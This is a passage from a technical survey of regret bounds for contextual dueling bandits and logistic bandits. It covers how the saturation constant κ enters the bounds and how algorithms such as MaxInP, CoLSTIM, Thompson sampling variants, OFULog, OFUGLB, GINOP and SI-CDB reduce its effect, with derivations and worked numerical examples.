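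A round can have large regret only if the learner shows a wide pair, and the answer to a wide pair adds a lot to V. Summing over rounds gives a total regret of at most 2β√(2TD) when β is at least LS, the largest possible reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the radius β is of order κ√d and the sum of widths is of order √(dT), so the regret is of order κd√T. Saha and Gopalan prove a bound of the same form and summarize it as d√T, treating κ as a constant.

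The constant can be enormous. For 10 features, a million rounds, λ = L = 1 and 95% confidence:

| Rewards between | κ | Bound on total regret | Largest regret possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 9.5 | 2.1 million | 2 million |
| −5 and 5 | 22,000 | 7.6 billion | 10 million |

In the second case, the bound becomes informative only after more than half a trillion rounds. The algorithm may do much better than these figures, which come from the proof.

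Deb and colleagues also use this analysis to make MaxInP reproducible. Two runs of MaxInP with the same options but fresh answers soon compare different pairs, which makes the dataset hard to reproduce or audit. Their version, RepMaxInP, selects the same pairs in both runs with probability at least 1 − ρ. It refits the weights only when the determinant of V has grown by a factor of e, which happens at most about D times, and it rounds each estimate to a random grid that the runs share. In the example with 10 features, that means at most 129 fits in a million rounds instead of one per round. Keeping the widths fixed between fits increases the bound by a factor of only √e, so even a learner that doesn't need reproducibility loses little by refitting this rarely.

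Rounding has a much larger effect. With ρ = 0.2 it multiplies the confidence radius by more than 6,000 in the same example, because the grid must be coarse enough that both runs round to the same point after every fit. The regret bound becomes κd³√T/ρ. Deb and colleagues tested their methods for finite sets of options but not RepMaxInP, so the practical effect with features is unknown.

### Choosing a leader, then a challenger

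MaxInP may show two options neither of which has the highest estimate. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, propose CoLSTIM, which picks one option at a time. The leader is the option with the highest estimated reward after the algorithm adds random noise, scaled by the uncertainty about that option. For the Bradley-Terry model, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, since the difference of two independent Gumbel variables has the logistic distribution behind σ. The challenger is the option with the highest optimistic score against the leader i,

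(x − xᵢ)ᵀθ̂ + c·w(x, xᵢ).

With no noise and c = 2, CoLSTIM would show the same pairs as MaxInP in all three rounds above.

The guarantee holds however small the noise is, because the challenger provides enough exploration. To see why, suppose the leader is simply the option with the highest estimate and c = β. The challenger's score is at least the best option's score, which is at least the leader's regret. Because the leader has the highest estimate, the challenger's estimated advantage over it can't be positive, so the leader's regret is at most βwₜ. Adding the largest plausible gap between leader and challenger limits the challenger's regret to 2βwₜ. The two bounds average 1.5βwₜ, slightly better than for MaxInP, and the elliptical potential lemma again gives κd√T.

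Bengs and colleagues also claim a rate of √(dT), but it requires the minimum eigenvalue of V to grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. For a learner with low regret, such growth is plausible only if the best option keeps changing direction.

In simulations by Bengs and colleagues with 50 options and 10 features, CoLSTIM had the lowest regret of the methods tested, and MaxInP did only slightly better than random choice. Saha and Gopalan had found MaxInP clearly better than its competitors with the same numbers of options and features. They didn't report their settings, so Bengs and colleagues chose 500 random rounds and a radius of √(d log T), which is above 8 for 1,000 rounds or more. That radius probably explains much of the difference. After 500 random comparisons of such options, MaxInP allows for an error of about 1.2 in the estimated reward gap of a typical pair, which is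 nearly three times the typical gap if the true weights have length 1. MaxInP then discards almost no options and shows the most uncertain pair of all, while CoLSTIM's leader is still likely to be a good option. CoLSTIM also took only about 7 seconds in total to choose its pairs, while MaxInP took roughly 160 because it has to check every pair of options.

### Two draws from the posterior

Thompson sampling uses randomness instead of a confidence radius. The learner draws one set of weights from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set is given the comparisons so far, and picks the best option under that draw. For duels, it makes two independent draws and compares the best option from each. Wu and Liu introduced Double Thompson Sampling, a version for finite sets of options, in 2016. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) describes how to use this method with a Bradley-Terry posterior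 when a language model judges its own candidate answers.

Two draws usually pick different answers only if the data leave doubt about which is best, so the method needs no added bonus for pairs whose gap is uncertain. In round 2 above, the estimated gap between D and E is 0.51 with a standard error of about 1, so a draw ranks E above D about 31% of the time. F lies midway between them and never ranks first. The two draws therefore pick D and E about 43% of the time. Otherwise they pick the same answer twice, which gives no information. MaxInP would show D and E every time.

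Ordinary Thompson sampling can explore too little in the worst case. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) corrects this by making it more likely to draw weights under which the best option has a high reward. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapt the correction to duels. Because an answer depends only on the difference between two options, their extra term favors weights under which the best option has a much higher reward than the option picked by the other draw. They prove an expected regret of order d√T.

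The detailed version of the theorem has a multiplier of e^B, where B limits the length of the weights and features have length at most 1. Gaps can then reach 2B, so κ is about e^(2B) and the multiplier is about √κ. With B = 5, the multiplier is about 148, compared with about 22,000 if it were κ. The proof works directly with the likelihood, and a squared error in the gaps changes the expected likelihood by at least about 1/κ times that squared error. The squared error can therefore grow in proportion to κ, and the error in proportion to √κ. In the analysis of MaxInP, the squared error grows with κ².

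Li, Zhao and Gu ran simulations with 32 options, 5 to 15 features and 2,500 rounds. Thompson sampling had much lower regret than MaxInP and CoLSTIM, even though the competitors used the best of four exploration settings. It also did well without the feel-good term, which suggests that the worst case this term corrects for is rare. The theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior, but the simulations approximated these draws with noisy gradient steps.

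### The lower bound and the missing κ

Saha and Gopalan derive a lower bound on regret of order √(dT) from ordinary linear bandits. If the rewards of two options are observed with independent Gumbel noise, the option with the higher observation wins with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. An algorithm for duels can therefore solve a linear bandit problem with that noise, so it can't beat the known limits for that problem. Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel comes close to this bound for a small number K of options, with regret of order κ√(dT log K). Li, Zhao and Gu prove a stronger bound, of order d√T, when the options fill the whole unit ball in every round.

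A calculation explains the rate d√T. Suppose each of the d weights is +√(d/T) or −√(d/T). A difference vector has squared length at most 4, so T comparisons provide an average of at most 4T/d units of measurement per weight. The standard error of a typical weight is then at least about √(d/T), as large as the weight itself, so the learner gets the sign wrong for a constant fraction of the weights. The best reward is d/√T, and the learner loses a constant fraction of it in every round, which adds up to order d√T over T rounds.

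All the options in this hard problem are nearly tied. With 10 features and a million rounds, the largest gap is 0.02 and every slope is within 0.01% of 1/4. This lower bound, like the one for fixed datasets, therefore doesn't show whether widely spread rewards make learning harder by a factor of κ, by √κ or not at all.

The bound of Di and colleagues doesn't settle this either. It replaces √T with the square root of the total variance of the answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the variance of each answer equals the slope of the logistic function at that comparison, so saturated comparisons add little to the total. But a learner with low regret soon compares mostly near-ties, where the variance is close to 1/4, and the rate returns to d√T. The confidence radius in their algorithm also still contains κ.

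## Using the slope where the data lie

The bound of κd√T for duels contains κ because the proof replaces every slope with the smallest possible one. Researchers first learned to avoid this in a simpler problem, the logistic bandit. In each round the learner shows one option with features x and observes a yes or no, such as whether a user clicks on an advertisement. The chance of a yes is σ(xᵀθ*), so each round is a Bradley-Terry comparison against a fixed opponent with reward 0. The likelihood, V and H have the same formulas as before, with x in place of the difference vector z. The slope depends on how good the shown option is, whereas in a duel it depends on how close the two options are. Regret is the lost probability of a yes. Features have length at most 1 and weights have length at most S, so rewards lie between −S and S and κ is about e^S.

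*Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an advertisement that users click 0.1% of the time, which puts κ near 1,000. Using the worst-case slope wastes the most information when the data lie where the curve is steep. Suppose a learner has 1,000 answers about options with rewards between −1 and 1, but rewards of up to 10 are possible. Every slope in the data is at least 0.197, but a proof that uses the worst case counts each as 1/22,000. All 1,000 answers together then count for less information than any one of them carries.

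### How fast the slope can change

The slopes at the data depend on the unknown θ*, so a proof has to relate them to slopes at the estimated weights. This is possible because the slope changes gradually in relative terms. Its derivative is σ″ = σ′(1 − 2σ), and 1 − 2σ lies between −1 and 1, so |σ″| ≤ σ′. This property is called self-concordance. It means that log σ′ changes by at most 1 when the reward changes by 1, and therefore

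e^(−|u−v|) σ′(u) ≤ σ′(v) ≤ e^(|u−v|) σ′(u).

The slope falls by a factor of 2.70, just under e, between rewards of 5 and 6, for example, but by a factor of only 1.27 between 0 and 1.

The error of the regularized estimate depends on the noise Z through (H̄ + λI)Δ = Z − λθ*, where the older proofs replace the averaged information matrix H̄ with V/κ. Integrating the left-hand inequality above shows instead that the average slope between u and v is at least σ′(u)/(1 + |u − v|). If the estimate also has length at most S, no reward differs by more than 2S between the two sets of weights, so H̄ is at least H/(1 + 2S), with H taken at the true weights. Write H_λ for H + λI. Using this inequality once for the error and once for the noise gives

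√(ΔᵀH_λΔ) ≤ (1 + 2S)(√(ZᵀH_λ⁻¹Z) + √λ·S).

The bound has the same form as the one with V, but with 1 + 2S in place of κ. For S = 10, that is 21 instead of 22,000.

### Measuring the noise by its variance

The basic martingale bound limits the noise relative to V, but the new error bound needs a limit relative to H_λ. Since H_λ is at least 1/κ times V + κλI, converting one limit into the other costs a factor of √κ. Faury and colleagues avoid the conversion by proving a new inequality, which builds the variance of each answer into the supermartingale:

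Mₜ(u) = exp(uᵀZₜ − uᵀHₜu).

Each answer multiplies Mₜ(u) by exp(εa − σ′a²), where a = uᵀx and ε is the noise in the answer. The noise has mean zero, variance σ′ and absolute value at most 1. When |a| ≤ 1, expanding e^(aε) as a series shows that its average is at most 1 + a²σ′, which is at most e^(a²σ′), so Mₜ(u) never rises on average. The basic bound instead subtracts a²/8 from the exponent for every answer, however predictable.

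The condition |a| ≤ 1 is necessary because a nearly certain answer still produces a rare upset with noise close to 1, and with a large a these upsets would dominate the average. The proof therefore averages Mₜ(u) only over vectors u in the unit ball. Cutting off the normal distribution there costs a factor of up to 2^d, which becomes d log 2 in the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once,

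√(ZᵀH_λ⁻¹Z) ≤ √λ/2 + (2/√λ)·[½ log(det H_λ/λ^d) + log(1/δ) + d log 2].

Statisticians call this a Bernstein-type bound because it uses the variance of the noise, while a Hoeffding-type bound uses only its range. With λ = d log T, the right-hand side is of order √(d log T) and doesn't contain κ. For 10 features, a million rounds, S = 10 and 95% confidence, it is about 12, compared with 186 if the basic bound is converted at the same λ. However, the large λ makes the bias term √λ·S about 118, so most of the remaining error bound comes from the regularization.

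### How κ moves to a lower-order term

Regret depends on errors in the predicted chance of a yes. For an option x, a Taylor expansion gives

σ(xᵀθ̂) − σ(xᵀθ*) ≈ σ′·xᵀΔ + ½σ″·(xᵀΔ)².

The error xᵀΔ is at most the confidence radius times the width √(xᵀH_λ⁻¹x). The linear term therefore needs only the slope at x and the information already collected. The quadratic term contains the squared width, and Faury and colleagues bound that by replacing H_λ with V/κ, which brings in a factor of κ. By the elliptical potential lemma, the widths add up to order √T over the run, but the squared widths add up only to order log T. The regret is therefore of order

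d√T + κd²,

up to logarithms and powers of S.

The lemma applies to a matrix that grows by a fixed amount in each round, but the estimated slopes of all past observations change whenever the learner refits the weights. To control these changes, the algorithm limits the reward that new estimates may assign to each option shown so far. The algorithm is impractical because the list of limits grows with every round and the estimate requires non-convex optimization. A simpler algorithm in the same paper has regret of order √κ·d√T, a rate that Filippi and colleagues had conjectured in 2010.

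### When saturation lowers regret

Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, show that a flat curve around the best option reduces regret. Let x* be the best option and define

κ* = 1/σ′(x*ᵀθ*),

one over the slope at its reward. Their algorithm, OFULog, searches all options and all plausible weights for the combination with the highest reward and shows that option. Its regret is of order d√(T/κ*) plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T.

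κ* comes from applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the sum of slope times width. With the confidence radius of order √d, the linear part of the regret is at most of order d√(Σσ′ₜ), where σ′ₜ is the slope at the option shown in round t. Because σ′ = σ(1 − σ), the slope changes by at most as much as the probability of a yes does. The slopes therefore sum to at most T/κ* + R, where R is the total regret. Apart from the quadratic part, R is at most of order d√(T/κ* + R), and solving for R gives a bound of order d√(T/κ*) + d².

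If users say yes to the best option 99.3% of the time, κ* is about 150 and the leading term is about a twelfth of d√T. This benefit depends on measuring regret in probability. Near the best option, a given loss in probability means a loss in reward about κ* times as large. The same near-best choices therefore have regret of order d√(κ*T) when it is measured in reward, which is about 12 times d√T.

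The quadratic part of the regret comes mostly from the early rounds. Where rewards are positive, σ curves downwards, so this part can't be positive. It can be large only for options that Abeille and colleagues call detrimental. If the best option has a positive reward, these are the options with rewards of −1 or less, which add a lot of regret and yield little information because the answer is nearly always no. Otherwise, they are the options where the slope is at most half the slope at the best option. The quadratic part is at most of order κd², and also at most of order d² plus the number of times the learner shows a detrimental option. It is of order d² + dK when there are only K detrimental options, and of order d³ when the options fill the unit ball, and neither depends on κ.

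Suppose a problem has 10 features, 100 million rounds and κ = 1,000, and users click the best advertisement 1% of the time, so that κ* is about 101. No learner can lose more than 1 million clicks. Leaving out logarithms, constants and powers of S, the successive bounds are:

| Order of the regret bound | Lost clicks |
|---|---|
| κd√T | 100 million |
| √κ·d√T | 3.2 million |
| d√T + κd² | 200,000 |
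| d√(T/κ*) + at most κd² | 10,000 + at most 100,000 |

Only the last two give any information here.

Abeille and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for options on the unit sphere. Whatever the true weights, once T is at least d²κ*, every algorithm has regret of at least order d√(T/κ*) on either those weights or some nearby alternative. A learner with low regret mostly shows options close to x*, so it learns little about the d − 1 directions perpendicular to θ*. Weights that differ in those directions have different best options, but the learner can't tell them apart. The bound treats S as a constant. According to *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024), its proof gives a rate smaller by a factor of S.

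### A shorter burn-in for fixed data

Self-concordance also improves the guarantee for a direction fixed in advance when nobody used the answers to choose the observations. The theorem of Li and colleagues requires λ_min(V) to be at least of order κ⁴d². Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, replace this with a condition on the observed options themselves. If the data contain m distinct feature vectors, every observed xₛ must satisfy

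xₛᵀH⁻¹xₛ ≤ 1/(d + log(6(2 + m)/δ)).

Then, for any fixed x of length at most 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|xᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ 3.5 √(xᵀH⁻¹x) · √log(2(2 + m)/δ).

The left-hand side of the condition is the approximate variance of an observed option's estimated reward. The condition therefore requires the learner to already know the reward of every option in the data fairly well, to within a standard error of about 0.2 with 10 features and a few thousand observations.

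The proof starts from Li and colleagues' expansion, in which a change E in the information matrix multiplies the noise over all directions. Let D be the largest error in the reward of any observed option. By self-concordance, E is at most of order D times H, so the error in any direction is at most its standard error times (√log(1/δ) + D√(d + log(1/δ))), up to constants. Applying this bound to the observed options gives an inequality with D on both sides. When their standard errors are small enough, the term containing D on the right is less than D/2, so we can subtract it from both sides. D is therefore small, which removes the factor of √d from the error in every other direction.

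Jun and colleagues write κ for the smallest slope. In our notation, their condition holds whenever λ_min(V) is at least (d + log(6(2 + m)/δ))/κ. In the earlier example with 10 features and true weights of length 1, this requires λ_min(V) to be about 115, which fewer than 3,000 random comparisons typically provide. The condition of Li and colleagues requires 137 million comparisons.

Jun and colleagues also report a flaw in how the algorithm of Li and colleagues sorts rounds into groups, which invalidates its regret bound of order √(dT log K). Their corrected algorithm achieves that rate without κ in the leading term, but they prove that the dependence on κ can't be removed entirely. In some problems, finding the best option takes exponentially many answers in d, even though that option is far ahead of the others.

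### Confidence sets from the likelihood itself

A confidence set can also consist simply of all weights that explain the answers almost as well as the best fit:

{θ : ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ̂) ≤ β²}.

The set is convex because ℓ is convex. It is narrow in directions where the data have a lot of curvature and wide elsewhere, without anyone choosing a matrix to measure distance. Abeille and colleagues introduced such a set to make OFULog practical for a finite list of options, since the algorithm then needs one convex optimization per option. However, their β² grows steeply with S. With 10 features, a million rounds, S = 10 and 95% confidence, β² is about 2.5 million. Setting all weights to zero gives a loss of only 693,000, so the set excludes almost nothing.

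Lee and colleagues prove that a much smaller value is enough:

β² = log(1/δ) + d log(2eSL/d),

where L limits how fast the loss can change with the weights and is at most (1 + S/2)T. In the same example, β² is about 176.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio exp(ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ)). For any fixed θ, each answer multiplies this ratio by the probability of the answer under θ divided by its true probability. The expected multiplier is 1, so the ratio is a martingale. Its average over all weights θ in the ball of radius S is also a martingale, so the chance that this average ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

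Now shrink the ball towards θ̂ by a factor c. The smaller ball contains a fraction c^d of the original volume, and the loss anywhere inside it exceeds ℓ(θ̂) by at most 2SLc. The average is therefore at least c^d · exp(ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ̂) − 2SLc). Unless the average has reached 1/δ, it follows that

ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ̂) ≤ log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2SLc,

and c = d/(2SL) gives the result. The proof doesn't use the slope at all, which is why neither κ nor a power of S appears.

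The resulting algorithm, OFUGLB, has regret of order d√(T/κ*) + κd², with no power of S in the leading term. When the available options change between rounds, κ* is one over the average slope at the best options. Lee and colleagues tested OFUGLB on problems with two features, 20 random options per round, 10,000 rounds and S between 4 and 10. With its theoretical settings and no tuning, it was among the best three of seven algorithms throughout and appeared to be the best for S = 8 and S = 10. The worst was an algorithm with a similar leading term in its bound, whose theoretical settings made it explore for the entire run. A smaller confidence set didn't always mean lower regret, since one older algorithm ended with a much smaller set than a simplified version of OFUGLB but had much higher regret.

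### Bounds without a separate factor for the number of features

The d log 2 term in the inequality of Faury and colleagues is a problem when the number of features, d, is large. For the 4,096 features of a typical language model, the term is 2,839, even if the answers vary almost entirely in 20 directions. In kernel methods, where the reward can be any sufficiently smooth function, d may be infinite, which makes the bound useless. The basic martingale bound avoids this problem because it depends only on a log-determinant, but it does not use the variance.

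In 2025, three groups independently proved inequalities that use the variance and are dimension-free. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration*, use "dimension-free" to mean that d doesn't appear as a separate factor. The log-determinant can still grow in proportion to d when the data vary in every direction. They also give a version that estimates the variance from the observations, so the learner doesn't need to know it beforehand.

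In *Generalized Kernelized Bandits*, Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025) bound the round-to-round changes in the squared norm of the noise with Freedman's inequality, which limits a martingale by its accumulated variance. Their algorithm has regret of order γ_T√(T/κ*). Here γ_T is the maximal information gain, which is half the largest possible log-determinant and replaces d.

In *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025) divide the directions into two groups as data arrive. They apply the inequality of Faury and colleagues to those with a lot of data and the basic bound to the rest. The number of directions with a lot of data is at most three times the information gain, so the total number of features doesn't matter. Their simple ellipsoidal confidence sets make the algorithm easier to state but raise the leading term of the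 regret from (1 + S)² to (1 + S)⁶.

With few features, the older inequality still gives a better bound. In the example with 10 features and a million rounds, it limits the noise to about 12, while the bounds of Metelli and colleagues and of Akhavan and colleagues, with their published constants, are both above 200. Akhavan and colleagues note that a longer proof would make their constants much smaller.

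### Recommending one option after exploration

In some applications only the final choice matters. A company may test many options on a few users and then offer one option to everybody. The simple regret is the suboptimality gap measured in the probability of a yes, so the options shown during testing cost nothing. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, prove that in the worst case it is at least of order

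d/√(κ*T)

once T is at least of order κ*d². They define κ* as the inverse slope of σ at the best option, as Abeille and colleagues do.

The earlier lower bound doesn't apply here, because it relies on the learner avoiding bad options. In the new hard problem, every option is about equally uninformative, so free exploration doesn't help. Each option is a list of d signs, and so are the hidden weights. An option's reward is m plus ε times the average agreement between the two lists, so every reward lies between m − ε and m + ε. When m is large, all the options are in the same flat part of the curve.

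Each wrong sign adds about 2ε/(κ*d) to the loss in probability. Each answer gives information of order ε²/(κ*d²) about a single sign, so T answers can't determine the signs reliably if ε is about d√(κ*/T). The learner then gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong and loses order ε/κ*, or d/√(κ*T), in probability. Saturation divides the information per answer by κ*, but it also divides the loss in probability from each mistake by κ*. The loss in reward is of order ε, or d√(κ*/T), so it grows with κ*, and keeping it constant takes a number of rounds proportional to κ*.

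Their algorithm MULOG matches the bound up to logarithms. In each round it shows the option with the largest value of

√σ′(xᵀθ) · √(xᵀL⁻¹x)

over all plausible weights θ. The matrix L is a cautious version of H_λ that gives each past observation the smallest slope that was plausible when the learner made it. L can only grow and the set of plausible weights can only shrink, so the largest uncertainty never rises. At the end it is therefore no larger than its average over the run, which is of order √(d/T). Multiplying by the confidence radius, √d, and by the remaining factor √σ′, which is about 1/√κ* near the best option, gives d/√(κ*T). The full bound has a further term that is polynomial in κ but shrinks faster, as T^(−3/4). A cheaper algorithm, THATS, replaces the search over weights with a single random draw, and its bound is larger by a factor of √d.

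A learner could also achieve the same rate on average by running a low-regret algorithm and recommending one of its past choices at random. But such an algorithm avoids bad options, which may be the most informative. If users say yes to the best option 99.3% of the time, each answer about an option they accept half the time gives about 38 times as much information about any feature with the same value in both options.

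Liu and colleagues tested this in simulations with 128 candidate options whose rewards lay between 3 and 5. They then added 14 options with rewards near 0, too poor to recommend. MULOG and THATS showed these poor options often and reduced simple regret to 0.01 within a few hundred rounds in most runs, compared with several thousand rounds before the options were added. Ordinary Thompson sampling and uniformly random choice improved less, and less consistently, because neither selects options based on how informative they are.

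## Why two near-best options make an informative pair

A learner in a logistic bandit may spend nearly every round on a flat part of the logistic curve, because it keeps showing options with extreme rewards. A duel between two near-best options avoids this problem. The gap between their rewards is near zero, so the slope is near its maximum of 1/4, whatever the level of the rewards.

Neither option can be better than the best one, so the gap between them is at most the sum of their shortfalls, which is twice the average regret ρ of the round. If ρ is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2 and the slope is at least 0.2475, or 99% of the maximum. Two algorithms from September 2026, GINOP (Ben Yahmed and colleagues) and SI-CDB (Zhang and colleagues), use this fact to remove κ from the leading term of the regret, even when rewards are not linear in known features.

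The argument holds only if both options are good. If a learner pairs the best option with one that is 5 units worse, the weak regret is zero but the slope is only 0.0066. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learner should control the regret of both options even if users care about only one of them. Two equally poor options also have a slope of 1/4, but showing them adds a lot of regret.

A steep slope isn't enough by itself, because the difference vector may be short, or zero if an option is compared with itself. The most useful pairs have nearly equal rewards for different reasons, such as an accurate but blunt answer and a friendly but less accurate one.

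### Earlier algorithms for linear rewards

Di, He and Gu (2024) had already used this observation for linear rewards in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. In their problem, an adversary sees each pair and its answer and may flip up to C answers. They prove that, for general preference curves with slopes of at least 1/κ, every algorithm has regret of at least order κ(d√T + dC) on some problem. Their algorithm RCDB matches this bound up to logarithmic factors by giving less weight to answers about very uncertain pairs, where a false answer would do the most damage.

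The hard problem in that proof uses a curve whose slope is only 1/κ even at a gap of zero, so near-best pairs have no advantage. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, and a second algorithm, RCDB-S, exploits this. For each pair shown, it calculates the largest gap that is still plausible and takes the slope there as a cautious estimate of the true slope. It weights the pair's zzᵀ by this estimate, so a pair that is clearly a near-tie counts almost fully. If rewards lie between −B and B, the leading term of the regret is of order B^1.5·d√T and has no factor of κ.

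The number of flipped answers is still multiplied by κ, because the adversary can wait for a saturated comparison. At a gap of 5, a single flipped answer has as much influence as the one upset expected among 150 honest answers.

RCDB and RCDB-S choose the pair with the highest sum of the two estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap between them. This rule comes from the variance-aware paper by Di and colleagues. Their main algorithm, VACDB, sorts comparisons into layers, each with half the uncertainty of the one before. When every remaining pair is certain enough, it discards options whose estimated rewards are too low and moves to the next layer. If answers contained no noise, its regret would be of order d, treating κ as a constant.

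Di and colleagues tuned the confidence radius of every algorithm in simulations with 5 features, 32 options and 4,000 rounds, and VACDB had the lowest average regret. A simpler algorithm that used only the new rule for choosing pairs did slightly better than MaxInP, which suggests that the rule helps a little even without the layers.

### How GINOP chooses a pair

GINOP applies the same rule to any class of reward functions. Each round has four steps:

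1. Find the reward function r̂ in the class that best fits the earlier answers.
2. Form a confidence set of all functions whose total loss exceeds that of r̂ by at most β.
3. For each pair, let ω(a, b) be the largest difference between the gaps that two functions in the set assign to it.
4. Show the pair with the highest r̂(a) + r̂(b) + ω(a, b).

Suppose answers A, B and C have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.6. The uncertainty ω is 0.8 for A and B, 1.0 for A and C, and 0.9 for B and C. Adding each pair's rewards and uncertainty gives scores of 2.75, 2.6 and 2.45, while showing A twice scores 2.0. GINOP shows A and B because that pair scores highest. If the confidence set is symmetric around the estimate, C could still be the best answer, so MaxInP would keep it and show A and C, the most uncertain pair. The estimated regret would be 0.175 higher than for showing A and B.

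Di and colleagues' rule already chooses both options jointly for linear rewards, although Ben Yahmed and colleagues present this as a distinguishing feature of GINOP. GINOP differs more importantly in how it measures uncertainty. With linear rewards, its uncertainty measure ω(a, b) is proportional to √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the difference vector of a and b, so it uses the information matrix H with its actual slopes instead of V.

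### From uncertainty to regret in GINOP

Let x* be the best option, and suppose that the confidence set contains the true reward r. The fitted gap between x* and a can't be too low by more than ω(x*, a), so

r(x*) − r(a) ≤ r̂(x*) − r̂(a) + ω(x*, a).

The same holds for b. GINOP could also have shown x* with b instead of a with b. Since it didn't, that pair scored no higher, and therefore

r̂(x*) − r̂(a) ≤ ω(a, b) − ω(x*, b).

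Swapping a and b gives r̂(x*) − r̂(b) ≤ ω(a, b) − ω(x*, a). Adding these four inequalities cancels the uncertainties about x* and leaves 2ρ ≤ 2ω(a, b). The average regret of a round is therefore at most the uncertainty about the pair shown.

The next step brings in the slope. It changes by at most 1/4 per unit of gap, and the gap is at most 2ρ, so 1/4 ≤ σ′ + ρ/2. Taking square roots gives 1/2 ≤ √σ′ + √(ρ/2). Multiplying by 2ω and summing over rounds, the total regret R satisfies

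R ≤ Σ ωₜ ≤ 2 Σ √σ′ₜ·ωₜ + √2 Σ √ρₜ·ωₜ.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most √(R·Σωₜ²). Solving for R gives

R ≤ 4 Σ √σ′ₜ·ωₜ + 4 Σ ωₜ².

The first sum weights each uncertainty by the slope at the pair the learner compared, so κ doesn't appear in its bound. The second sum has no such weights, and bounding it with the smallest possible slope introduces a factor of κ. However, the second sum grows only logarithmically with T, while the first grows as √T.

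### How SI-CDB chooses a pair

SI-CDB picks one option at a time. The target a is the option with the highest fitted reward r̂. The comparator b comes from a search over all options and all functions f in the confidence set for the highest value of

2f(b) − r̂(b) − 2f(a).

Adding 2r̂(a), which doesn't affect the choice, turns this into

r̂(b) + 2[(f(b) − f(a)) − (r̂(b) − r̂(a))].

The comparator should thus be an option with a high estimated reward whose advantage over the target could plausibly be much larger than estimated. If the confidence set is symmetric around r̂, the bracket's maximum is ω(a, b)/2. The score is then r̂(b) + ω(a, b), as in GINOP once a is fixed. In the example above, SI-CDB also shows A and B. The two algorithms can choose different pairs when the most valuable pair doesn't include the option with the highest estimate.

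Zhang and colleagues chose the coefficients 2, −1 and −2 so that the regret depends only on errors about the pair shown. Let r̃ be the function f that the search selects. Write g, ĝ and g̃ for the gap between a and b under the true reward r, the fit r̂ and r̃. The search could have selected x* together with r, so

2r(x*) − r̂(x*) − 2r(a) ≤ 2r̃(b) − r̂(b) − 2r̃(a).

This inequality limits 2r(x*) in the summed regret of the round, 2r(x*) − r(a) − r(b). Since a has the highest fitted reward, r̂(x*) is at most r̂(a). Together these give

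summed regret ≤ ĝ + g − 2g̃ = (ĝ − g) + 2(g − g̃).

The regret is therefore at most the error of the fitted gap plus twice the error of the optimistic gap.

The proof then fixes a threshold u and divides the rounds into two groups. In the accurate rounds, both errors are at most u. The summed regret is then at most 3u, so the true gap is at most 3u and the estimated gaps are at most 4u. All the relevant slopes are therefore at least σ′(4u), which is close to 1/4 when u is small. In every other round, at least one error exceeds u. The proof counts these rounds and assigns each the largest possible regret, 4B. The algorithm doesn't use u, so the proof can use whichever value gives the best bound.

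### Counting how often a learner can be surprised

Both proofs still have to bound how often a function can fit the past answers yet be badly wrong about the next pair. For linear rewards, the elliptical potential lemma gives this bound using the determinant of V. A general class of functions has no such matrix, so the proofs use the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013.

Let L_f(z) be the expected excess loss of function f on pair z. This is the KL divergence between the true answer probabilities and those that f predicts. Zhang and colleagues use a definition from Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*. A pair z is independent of earlier pairs z₁, …, zₙ at threshold τ if some f in the class satisfies

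Σᵢ L_f(zᵢ) ≤ τ and L_f(z) > τ.

In other words, f fits all the earlier pairs and is still wrong about z. The localized eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some single threshold τ between ε and η, every pair is independent of those before it. The global version puts no upper limit on τ.

A counting argument shows that the dimension limits the number of surprises. Every function in the confidence set has a total excess loss of at most 4β on past pairs. Suppose we sort the surprising pairs, those with a loss above τ, into groups so that each pair is independent of the earlier ones in its group. No group can be longer than the dimension, so many surprises require many groups. Eventually a surprising pair arrives that depends on every group. The function with a loss above τ on that pair must then also have a total loss above τ on each group. Since its total loss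 on past pairs is at most 4β, there must be fewer than 4β/τ groups. The number of surprises is therefore at most about (4β/τ + 1) times the dimension.

The global dimension is unsuitable for saturated comparisons. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that for generalized linear models it can be bounded only if the slope stays away from zero. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that it can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. With their constants, this lower bound exceeds the number of features only when rewards can reach about 245, so it doesn't show how large the dimension is for ordinary reward ranges.

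The upper limit η solves the problem by excluding large errors. For linear rewards between −B and B, Zhang and colleagues show that if η is at most σ′(2B)/4, they only have to consider functions whose gaps are within 1 of the true gaps. Self-concordance then ensures that the slope changes by a factor of at most e. The dimension is at most of order d log(1 + B²/ε), with no factor of κ.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead change how they measure the error on the new pair. With g(z) as the true gap and g_f(z) as the gap under f, their locally sensitive eluder dimension uses the conditions

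Σᵢ L_f(zᵢ) ≤ ε² and σ′(g(z))·(g_f(z) − g(z))² > ε².

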